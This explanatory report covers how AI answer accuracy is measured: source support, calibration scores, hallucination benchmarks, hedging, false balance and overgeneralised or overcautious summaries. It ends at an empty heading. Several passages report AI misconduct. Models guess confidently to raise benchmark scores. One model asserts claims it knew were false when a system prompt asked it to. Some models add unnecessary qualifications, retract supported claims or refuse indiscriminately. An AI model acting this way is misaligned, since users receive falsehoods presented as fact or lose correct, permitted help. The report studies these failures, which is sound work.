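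In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them, mostly because the pages didn't contain the information. This figure is much lower than Oumi's, partly because Oumi counted whole answers rather than claims. If each claim independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Google responded, according to NPR, that an overview sometimes draws on several pages at once.

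Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so citing more credible sites may not make answers better supported. Sometimes a cited page fully supports an answer, but the reader ought to know who wrote the page.

In a September 2026 Politico article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), two NewsGuard analysts described a test of seven AI tools. They chose 12 "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. They then asked the tools about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, usually along with other sources. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. A voter would see what looked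 like a neutral summary with a link to a local newspaper.

The 48.2% applies only to topics that the sites had covered, so it doesn't measure how often voters meet these sources in general. An answer that cites a partisan source is also not necessarily false. The comparison between products is weak, because the percentages imply only 24 answers from each. ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 answers and Grok in 7, which is a real difference, but Claude's 12 and Gemini's 10 are practically the same. The tools cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts thought this might be because the left-leaning sites publish far more often.

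### Wrong compared with what?

None of these error rates shows whether AI has made people worse informed. The Decoder points out that web pages contain mistakes too, so the 9% error rate in the Oumi analysis could be better or worse than what people would have found by themselves. EBU's 45% also lacks a comparison. EBU acknowledges that all news organisations occasionally make these kinds of errors, but its journalists didn't grade news articles or pages of search results by the same five criteria.

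NPR and NewsGuard did make such a comparison. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines, and also collected the AI summaries that three of the search engines displayed.

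The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to challenge most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

The test was easier for search engines to pass, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots did better despite this, which makes their advantage more convincing. The summaries did worse than the links, but this may partly reflect the links' easier standard. A summary also appears above the ordinary links, so a reader who distrusts it can still scroll down.

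Bing showed summaries for under half of the questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 of them. Google complained that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Some of that context was hard to find. For example, Meta AI's answer wrongly attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

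After NPR shared the failures with the companies, Bing stopped showing summaries for the questions it had failed, and Google said it had already updated some of its answers. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore show an improvement, even if nothing had changed for untested questions.

Propaganda is also a special case. The graders checked whether an answer got the central story right, not every sentence, so a wrong date in an otherwise good debunking would have passed. The results therefore don't show whether chatbots are more accurate than search engines on small facts. They suggest little difference in source quality, since the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's overviews were more credible on the whole than those on the first page of results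 beside them.

Even a fair comparison of pages leaves out what readers do with them. Someone who finds nothing useful in a list of links at least knows that they have no answer, whereas an AI summary nearly always supplies one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a question, 850 find the right answer using links alone, 60 find a wrong one and 90 give up. If they all instead believe AI summaries that are right 91% of the time, 910 end up right and 90 wrong. The summaries lead to 60 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, so they do more good than harm unless a wrong answer does over twice as much damage as a right answer does good.

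## Calibration scores and hedging failures

A wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning, because the warning gives the reader a reason to check. But if every answer carries the same warning, readers can't tell which ones to check, so a system should express doubt mainly about the answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers test this by asking a model to rate its confidence in each answer numerically, and by examining its use of phrases such as "probably" and "I'm not sure".

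### Scoring stated confidence

If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. When stated confidence varies, testers use the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers with similar stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average those gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The 100 answers in the example all belong to one group, so the ECE is 0.20.

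The Brier score, which meteorologists first used to grade weather forecasts, needs no grouping. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Had the model said 70% every time, it would have scored

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

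A model that gives every answer a 50% chance of being right also scores 0.25, however many answers it gets right, so by this measure giving 90% was no better than giving no indication of whether an answer was right.

More generally, if a model states confidence p in each of a set of answers and a share q of them are right, its Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. In the example it is 0.2², or 0.04, the difference between 0.25 and 0.21. Overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse, because the first term is smallest when p equals q.

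The model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reader tell which 30 answers to distrust. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, called the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination. The table compares the uniform model with one that varies its confidence.

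| | Uniform confidence | Varied confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on all 100 answers | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on the other 40 |
| Right answers | 70 | 54 of the 60, 16 of the 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Errors found by checking the 40 least confident answers | about 12 | 24 |

Both models make 30 errors and have a perfect ECE. A reader who has time to check 40 of the uniform model's answers must pick them at random and will find about 12 errors. If the reader checks 40 of the other model's answers instead, they will find about 24.

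Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If the second model's confidence levels were 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 40%, its ECE would rise to 0.21 but its AUC would stay the same. A developer could fix this by relabelling the two levels. Relabelling would not help the uniform model, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence will help readers find its subtle errors.

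### Why models guess

Most benchmarks don't ask for confidence and only count right answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a false answer. A model that has a 30% chance of naming the right year for a discovery therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a major reason why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Some errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, because facts like birthdays follow no pattern that a model could use to work out the ones it has hardly seen. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers want high benchmark scores, and guessing raises them.

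Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose chance of being right is p expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets

k = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. For 75% it costs 3, and for 90% it costs 9.

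Under this rule, a model scores higher if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. With the threshold at 75%, the model with 70% confidence on every question should decline them all, which scores 0. The model with varied confidence answers the 60 questions on which its confidence is 90%, gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and scores 54 − (6 × 3) = 36.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to match. They also want the main benchmarks to make this change, because one extra hallucination test will have little effect while the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing. The right threshold depends on the use, however. Someone brainstorming quiz questions may prefer a guess that is 40% likely to be right over no answer, but someone looking up a drug dose will not.

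### What a "hallucination rate" of 86% means

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert would be likely to know. Many of the models' errors are therefore small factual slips that an ordinary reader would miss. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

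The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The models' instructions leave out this scoring rule, although how cautious a model should be depends on it.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is

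incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. That is very different from how often it is wrong overall.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of the other 43, or 37, and a partial answer or none to the remaining 6. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives an index of 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the figure in *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. The same calculation is possible for two rivals, using their published indexes and hallucination rates.

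| Model (April 2026) | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy lead over Opus 4.7 could come entirely from guessing. If Opus had guessed on the 35% of questions where it gave a partial answer or none, and a third of those guesses had been right, it too would have reached about 57%, but with 23 more wrong answers per 100 questions. On questions like these, a reader can expect a definite answer from GPT-5.5 to be right about 61% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other two models.

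The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose one model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Its successor gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and declines 5. The hallucination rate rises from 50% to 75%, even though the successor gives many more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The rate is a fair measure of how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, but reports should always give accuracy alongside it.

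One weakness of the index, as Jackson and colleagues point out, is that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models they tested. But even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the implied threshold to 33%.

### Current models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so newer results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try at first, ranked first on the new version at its launch. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed it with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% around the beginning of November. Claude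 Opus 5.5 was second with an index of 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46 but had the highest accuracy, 68%.

By these figures, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Which one did better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Implied threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
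| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 ranks ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.1, because it might have declined more questions if it had been told the penalty.

OpenAI's newest models still guess a lot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. If Astra gets two-thirds of the questions right, a 59% rate means it answers about 20% of all the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the results page, 4%, so a strong model doesn't have to guess this much.

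Some of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues wanted now exists. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its overall ranking of models on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on avoiding hallucinations. Although accuracy has more weight, guessing often lowers a model's total. A model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest earns 5 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. If it guesses on the other half and gets a fifth of them right, its accuracy rises to 60% but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, so its total falls from 10 points to 6. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

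Anthropic ran the benchmark's public questions on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's.

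An unchanged net score means that the additional right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out. If the two models know the same amount, Mythos 5.1 was right on about half the questions that only it answered. If Mythos 5.1 knows more, its extra guesses were right less often than that. A benchmark with a 50% threshold treats this as a draw, but a user who can't tell the guesses from the other answers now gets more wrong answers. The test is also fairly small. The public set had about 600 questions when Jackson and colleagues released it, which gives a sampling error margin of around six points on a scale from −100 to 100.

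### Missing doubt and blanket doubt

BullshitBench tests whether models push back on 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how a company's switch from tabs to spaces in its code will affect customer retention. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more computation per answer, on about 35%. Peter Gostev of the model-comparison site Arena.ai thinks reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense. He may be right, but with only 100 questions, the ten-point gap could be due to chance.

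A model may express doubt when asked directly whether something is true but not when a question assumes it is. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. The six main models wrongly treated a concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The models often had the information they needed to object but went along with the question's assumption. Someone who has picked up a false idea will probably ask the second kind of question.

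The same benchmark shows why low hallucination rates can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B invented a meaning 7.3% of the time and Qwen 2.5 did so 9.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3. But the models that most often declined to describe invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their apparent skill was indiscriminate refusal. These are small models, some of them from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. Testing real concepts alongside invented ones is still useful, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions.

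Larger commercial models have had the problem too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about people, places and other entities, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, each declined about half of the questions. Those refusals may have been appropriate, since a model that doesn't know half the answers should decline half the questions. A tester could check by requiring an answer to each declined question and counting how many are right. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines at least explain where to find reliable information.

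### Doubt in words

AA-Omniscience forces a choice between answering and declining. Models must give only the answer, without explanation. In one example provided to the grader, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted. In an ordinary conversation that hedge would be helpful, because it narrows the search to two names and makes clear that the answer needs checking.

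To judge a model's hedges, testers need to know how sure the model is. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes a method that asks a model the same question many times and takes the share of its answers that agree as its internal confidence. A second model then reads the original answer and estimates how confident it sounds. A smaller gap between the two numbers means the wording is more faithful. The method concerns the model's own doubt, rather than the hedges that a summary may drop from the research paper it describes.

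Applied to invented answers about the year of penicillin's discovery, the method works like this:

| Answer | How confident it sounds | How often the model repeats that date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1928." | 100% | 6 times in 10 | 0.4 |
| "It was probably 1928." | 70% | 6 times in 10 | 0.1 |
| "It may have been 1928, but I could be wrong." | 50% | 10 times in 10 | 0.5 |
| "It was 1929." | 100% | 10 times in 10 | 0 |

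The first answer should have been hedged but wasn't, and the third is hedged although the model is confident. The method penalises both, even though both dates are right. It doesn't penalise the last answer, because the model is consistently wrong and the answer's wording matches the model's confidence.

Most of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers in the test by Cicek and colleagues were stable errors, and a perfectly faithful model would have stated all of them without a hedge. Faithful wording can therefore warn readers about unstable errors but not stable ones, so a tester has to check accuracy separately.

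A simple average of the gaps can also hide a failure to hedge. A model that is nearly always consistent can state everything flatly and still have a small average gap, so Yona and colleagues weight all levels of internal confidence equally, from 0% to 100%. A model that never hedges then has an average gap of 0.5. But a model that sounds 50% sure of everything has an average gap of only 0.25, so even the corrected score gives a fairly good result to a model that hedges everything equally.

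Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to many more models and tasks in *MetaFaith* and found that most of the models did poorly. Simply prompting them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Some methods designed to make stated confidence match accuracy made the wording less faithful, because hedging an error that a model makes consistently improves calibration but doesn't reflect any doubt in the model. The paper's own prompts, which ask a model to reflect on its confidence before it chooses its words, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time.

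Agreement between repeated answers is only a stand-in for belief, and a model can be instructed to say things it does not believe. In another test in its September system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt (the hidden instructions from whoever runs the product) that asked it to assert claims it had recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but judged them low-harm, so better calibration would not have prevented it from asserting them.

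### How confident readers become

Even a well-chosen hedge is useful only if readers interpret it correctly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared a model's internal confidence with readers' confidence in its answers. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the study measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

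Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the answers than they should have been. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between readers' confidence and the model's the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that the model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. The model's explanations didn't convey this useful information about its reliability.

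Testing only a model's calibration can miss overconfidence in its readers. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 answers and its internal confidence in each is 70%. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. If fluent explanations lead readers to believe each answer with 90% confidence, the readers have an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25, the same as an equally accurate model that reports 90% confidence in every answer.

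Longer explanations also made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to sound unsure, fairly sure or sure, according to the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now out of date, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The effect of length will probably last longer because it comes from how readers respond.

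Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the tone and detail of AI responses separately. In their online experiment, 304 people in the United States used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how strongly they believed or agreed with 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, before and after reading an AI response to each. The response came in one of six versions, which combined low or high detail with one of three tones. High-detail responses included several facts, statistics and sources. Low-confidence responses used hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones used phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones used neither.

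On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Plain responses were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but emphatic responses were no more likely than hedged ones to do so. More detail made people move further and change sides more often. The paper gives the same average movement, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail, which must be a misprint. If 11.6 is right for low detail, the other averages imply about 14.7 for high detail.

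Wu and colleagues conclude that moderate confidence persuades best, but the tone they call medium states the answer flatly, with no hedge and no emphasis. They also observed that the language model wrote this way by default, so the most persuasive of the three tones was the one people get unless they ask for another. The evidence that "undoubtedly" makes an answer less persuasive is weaker than the evidence that hedging does, because the analysis compared the medium and emphatic tones only with the hedged one, not with each other.

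The AI was always right on the factual claims, although participants didn't know this. The share of claims they judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment therefore shows how wording changes the influence of a correct answer, but it can't show how many people would have accepted a wrong one. It also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Some of them may have distrusted the AI, so the results may slightly overstate its average influence.

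Because the AI was right, the results suggest how much harm unnecessary hedging does. People moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of cases after hedged responses, compared with about 17.5% for each of the other tones. These figures combine facts and opinions, but if the pattern holds for facts alone, hedging a correct answer pushes some readers towards a false belief. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Whether hedging helps on balance therefore depends on how well the model discriminates between its right and wrong answers. Readers benefit if the model hedges mostly on wrong answers, but if a model that is right 90% of the time hedges everything, nine out of ten hedges weaken a correct answer.

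## Measuring false balance and misleading summaries

A claim-by-claim check would pass the answer that some doctors prescribe antibiotics for a cold and others advise rest, because both kinds of doctor exist, even though the answer misrepresents their proportions. If 97 of 100 specialists hold one view and an answer quotes one specialist from each side, both quotations may be accurate, but a reader who knows nothing else would guess that the profession is evenly split. To detect this, a tester has to decide what the state of the evidence is and then compare the whole answer with it.

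The idea of false balance comes from research on newspapers. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how four leading US newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained it, although climate scientists were not evenly split. The reporters were following a professional norm of presenting both sides.

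Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how false balance affects readers. All participants saw a count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Even with the count, those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus. An AI answer that presents two sides often gives no count, so its effect could be larger, but Koehler's experiments didn't involve AI.

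### Answers to sceptical users

Chatbots tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, so they might give false balance when a user signals doubt. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) tested this on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions concerned an established fact, such as the main cause of warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. The user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The paper reports 135,000 single-turn responses, but the figures in its breakdown multiply to 202,500.

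A judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the scientific consensus. The scores barely changed with the user's attitude. Almost every response scored near 0 for false balance and near 3 for faithfulness, so a model that became firmer could not score higher, and one that became slightly less firm would usually still get a 3 for faithfulness.

Cheon therefore relied mainly on counts of words and phrases that assert a consensus, hedge, or set up two sides. In responses about climate change, Llama moved away from false balance when users were sceptical. Its rate of assertive phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones, while hedges and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's rate of assertive phrases rose by 0.054 and Mistral's by 0.002, and neither model moved towards false balance.

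Word counts can change because the tone changed, even if the position didn't. As a check, a separate judge compared Llama's responses to neutral and strongly sceptical users in pairs. It picked the response to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, so the shift was real but modest. Counting phrases from a list also misses false balance that doesn't use them, such as an answer that spends three paragraphs on evidence for vaccine safety and three on rumours without saying "on the other hand". In this case the judge, which read whole responses, found little false balance either.

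The models did less well in longer conversations. When the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, ending in conspiracy theories, Llama's average assertiveness fell only from 2.63 to 2.54. But its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50, and on some factual questions it went from the highest level of assertion to the lowest. Qwen weakened by 0.22 overall, and Mistral became firmer by 0.17. The number of questions was modest, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

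Even in single responses, Llama rebutted vaccine myths less assertively when the user was strongly sceptical. Its rate of assertive phrases fell by 0.050, whereas the rate in its rebuttals of climate myths rose by 0.133. Cheon considers this the most consequential result, because vaccines are the most safety-critical of the three subjects. The change in wording is small, however, and a less emphatic rebuttal may still reject the myth. Qwen behaved almost the same way on vaccines as on climate.

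Cheon also trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The best classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. Mistral's single responses may therefore have stayed steady only because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. A test of responses alone would score it the same as a model whose internal activity clearly reflected the doubt but whose position didn't change.

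The results may not apply to leading models. The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and date from 2024 or earlier. Cheon needed models whose internals outsiders can inspect, which rules out most of the strongest ones. The three also differed so much that they give little basis for predicting how another model would behave.

### When a both-sides answer fails

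A grading rubric can count false balance as an outright error. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses such a rubric to test whether a model keeps to the right answer when a user insists on a wrong one. The judge knows the right answer and passes or fails the model's last reply. The table applies the rubric to invented replies to someone who insists that antibiotics cure colds.

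| Reply | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see why it seems that way, but antibiotics don't work on colds." | Pass | States the truth |
| "They almost certainly won't help, because viruses cause colds." | Pass | Hedges mildly, but the truth is clear |
| "There are different views on this." | Fail | Leaves the wrong claim plausible |
| "I can't say." | Fail | Doesn't engage with a well-known fact |
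| "Where did you read that?" | Pass | Asks for clarification without accepting the claim |

The clarifying question passes even though the user still believes that antibiotics cure colds. That rule is defensible in a test of whether models give in to pressure, but a test of harm to readers would need a stricter one.

The rubric works only where someone has supplied a right answer. Wang and colleagues took nearly all of their 1,080 questions from established quizzes, which give a right and a wrong answer for each. The same rubric would fail some of the fairest replies to the question of whether the government should pay for everyone's healthcare.

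Their method also offers a way around the problem that Cheon's judge ran into, where nearly all scores were already at the end of the scale. Wang and colleagues put each question to a model 40 times and look for questions that it passes about half the time. They model the chance of passing as

1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. When the question is four units easier than the model's ability, the chance is 98%, and the same improvement raises it only to 99%. A tester who wants to detect small shifts towards false balance should therefore choose questions on which the model already slips fairly often.

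### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary can also mislead by dropping the limits that a study's authors put on their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- generics, which describe a whole category without words like "some" or "most", as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events"
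- findings in the present tense
- recommendations to do something

If a summary drew a broad conclusion and the original had none, they counted it as an overgeneralisation.

In one case, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them, without mentioning the doses, the placebo or the 26 weeks. A doctor might want to know all three, but a claim-checker with access to other trials might find nothing wrong.

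The table shows results for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which themselves contained a broad conclusion. The models date from around March 2025, when Peters and Chin-Yee tested them.

| Summaries with a broad conclusion | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

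Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. The drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be chance.

Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries, a share about four and a half times as high. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the summaries as 39 times more likely to contain broad conclusions, but that figure is a ratio of odds. They also recommend Claude for summaries because its results didn't differ significantly from the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of 2, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

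For 100 medical articles, specialists' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* drew broad conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the AI summaries as for the specialists'. But these specialists write for other doctors. University press offices would be a weaker standard because they have reasons to exaggerate.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, and a broad conclusion can be correct. Many trials have shown that statins reduce cardiovascular events, so a summary that turns one trial's past-tense result into that general statement leaves the reader with a true belief. The categories also treat trivial and serious changes alike. For example, two summaries both counted as shifts to the present tense. DeepSeek's changed little more than the tense when it stated that bariatric surgery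 "is associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity. ChatGPT-4o's also turned a correlation into a cause, changing a finding that healthy factors "were associated" with a lower risk of diabetes into a claim that healthy choices lower the risk.

In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions in different wordings to 432 people, and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, conclusions in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than generics. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, so a researcher who writes one may not realise how broadly the public will interpret it. Both models rated generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did.

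Participants also chose the best wording for a hypothetical finding about a treatment. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic and 64% chose "this study suggests", but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. This may help explain why models write so many generics, but it isn't a replication, since nobody in the study summarised a paper.

### Too much caution in newer models

Some of the newest models make the opposite mistake. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or restricted 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, writing that they did not hold or had not been shown. The corresponding figures were 15% and 0.2% for GPT-4o, and 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so this isn't a general trend among leading models.

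Whether such caution is a fault depends on what the tester compares it with. The models saw only one paragraph, so Liao and colleagues had two doctoral students check some of the rewrites against the full papers. These rewrites came from the prompt that produced the most caution, which asked for answers to a reviewer's likely concerns. Of 48 changes that GPT-6 Astra made to claims, both students judged 28 warranted and 10 unnecessary. The retractions mostly corrected overstatements. The qualifications that models added were less useful. Both students judged 36 out of 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

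In one unnecessary change, GPT-6 Astra replaced a supported finding with a doubt. The original paper had concluded that the journal eLife's summaries simplify their papers more, and its readability scores confirmed this. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead, correctly, that authorship and length alone do not show how much a summary simplifies.

The wording of the request strongly affects the results. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra retracted claims as often as it did when they mentioned peer review. In 2025, by contrast, asking for accuracy had made most models' summaries broader. This doesn't show that the bias has reversed, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising a paper. But it is a good reason not to assume that figures from March 2025 describe current models.

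Automatic grading could make the problem worse. Two AI reviewers gave the cautious rewrites higher marks, and removing only the qualifications lowered those marks by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Four doctoral students, a very small sample, found GPT-6 Astra's cautious rewrites harder to read than its polished ones. They rated how certain the authors seemed at 3.4 out of 5 in the cautious rewrites and 4.4 in the polished ones. If developers train models on AI reviewers' scores, the models may write more cautiously than readers want.

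### Selective truths and weasel words

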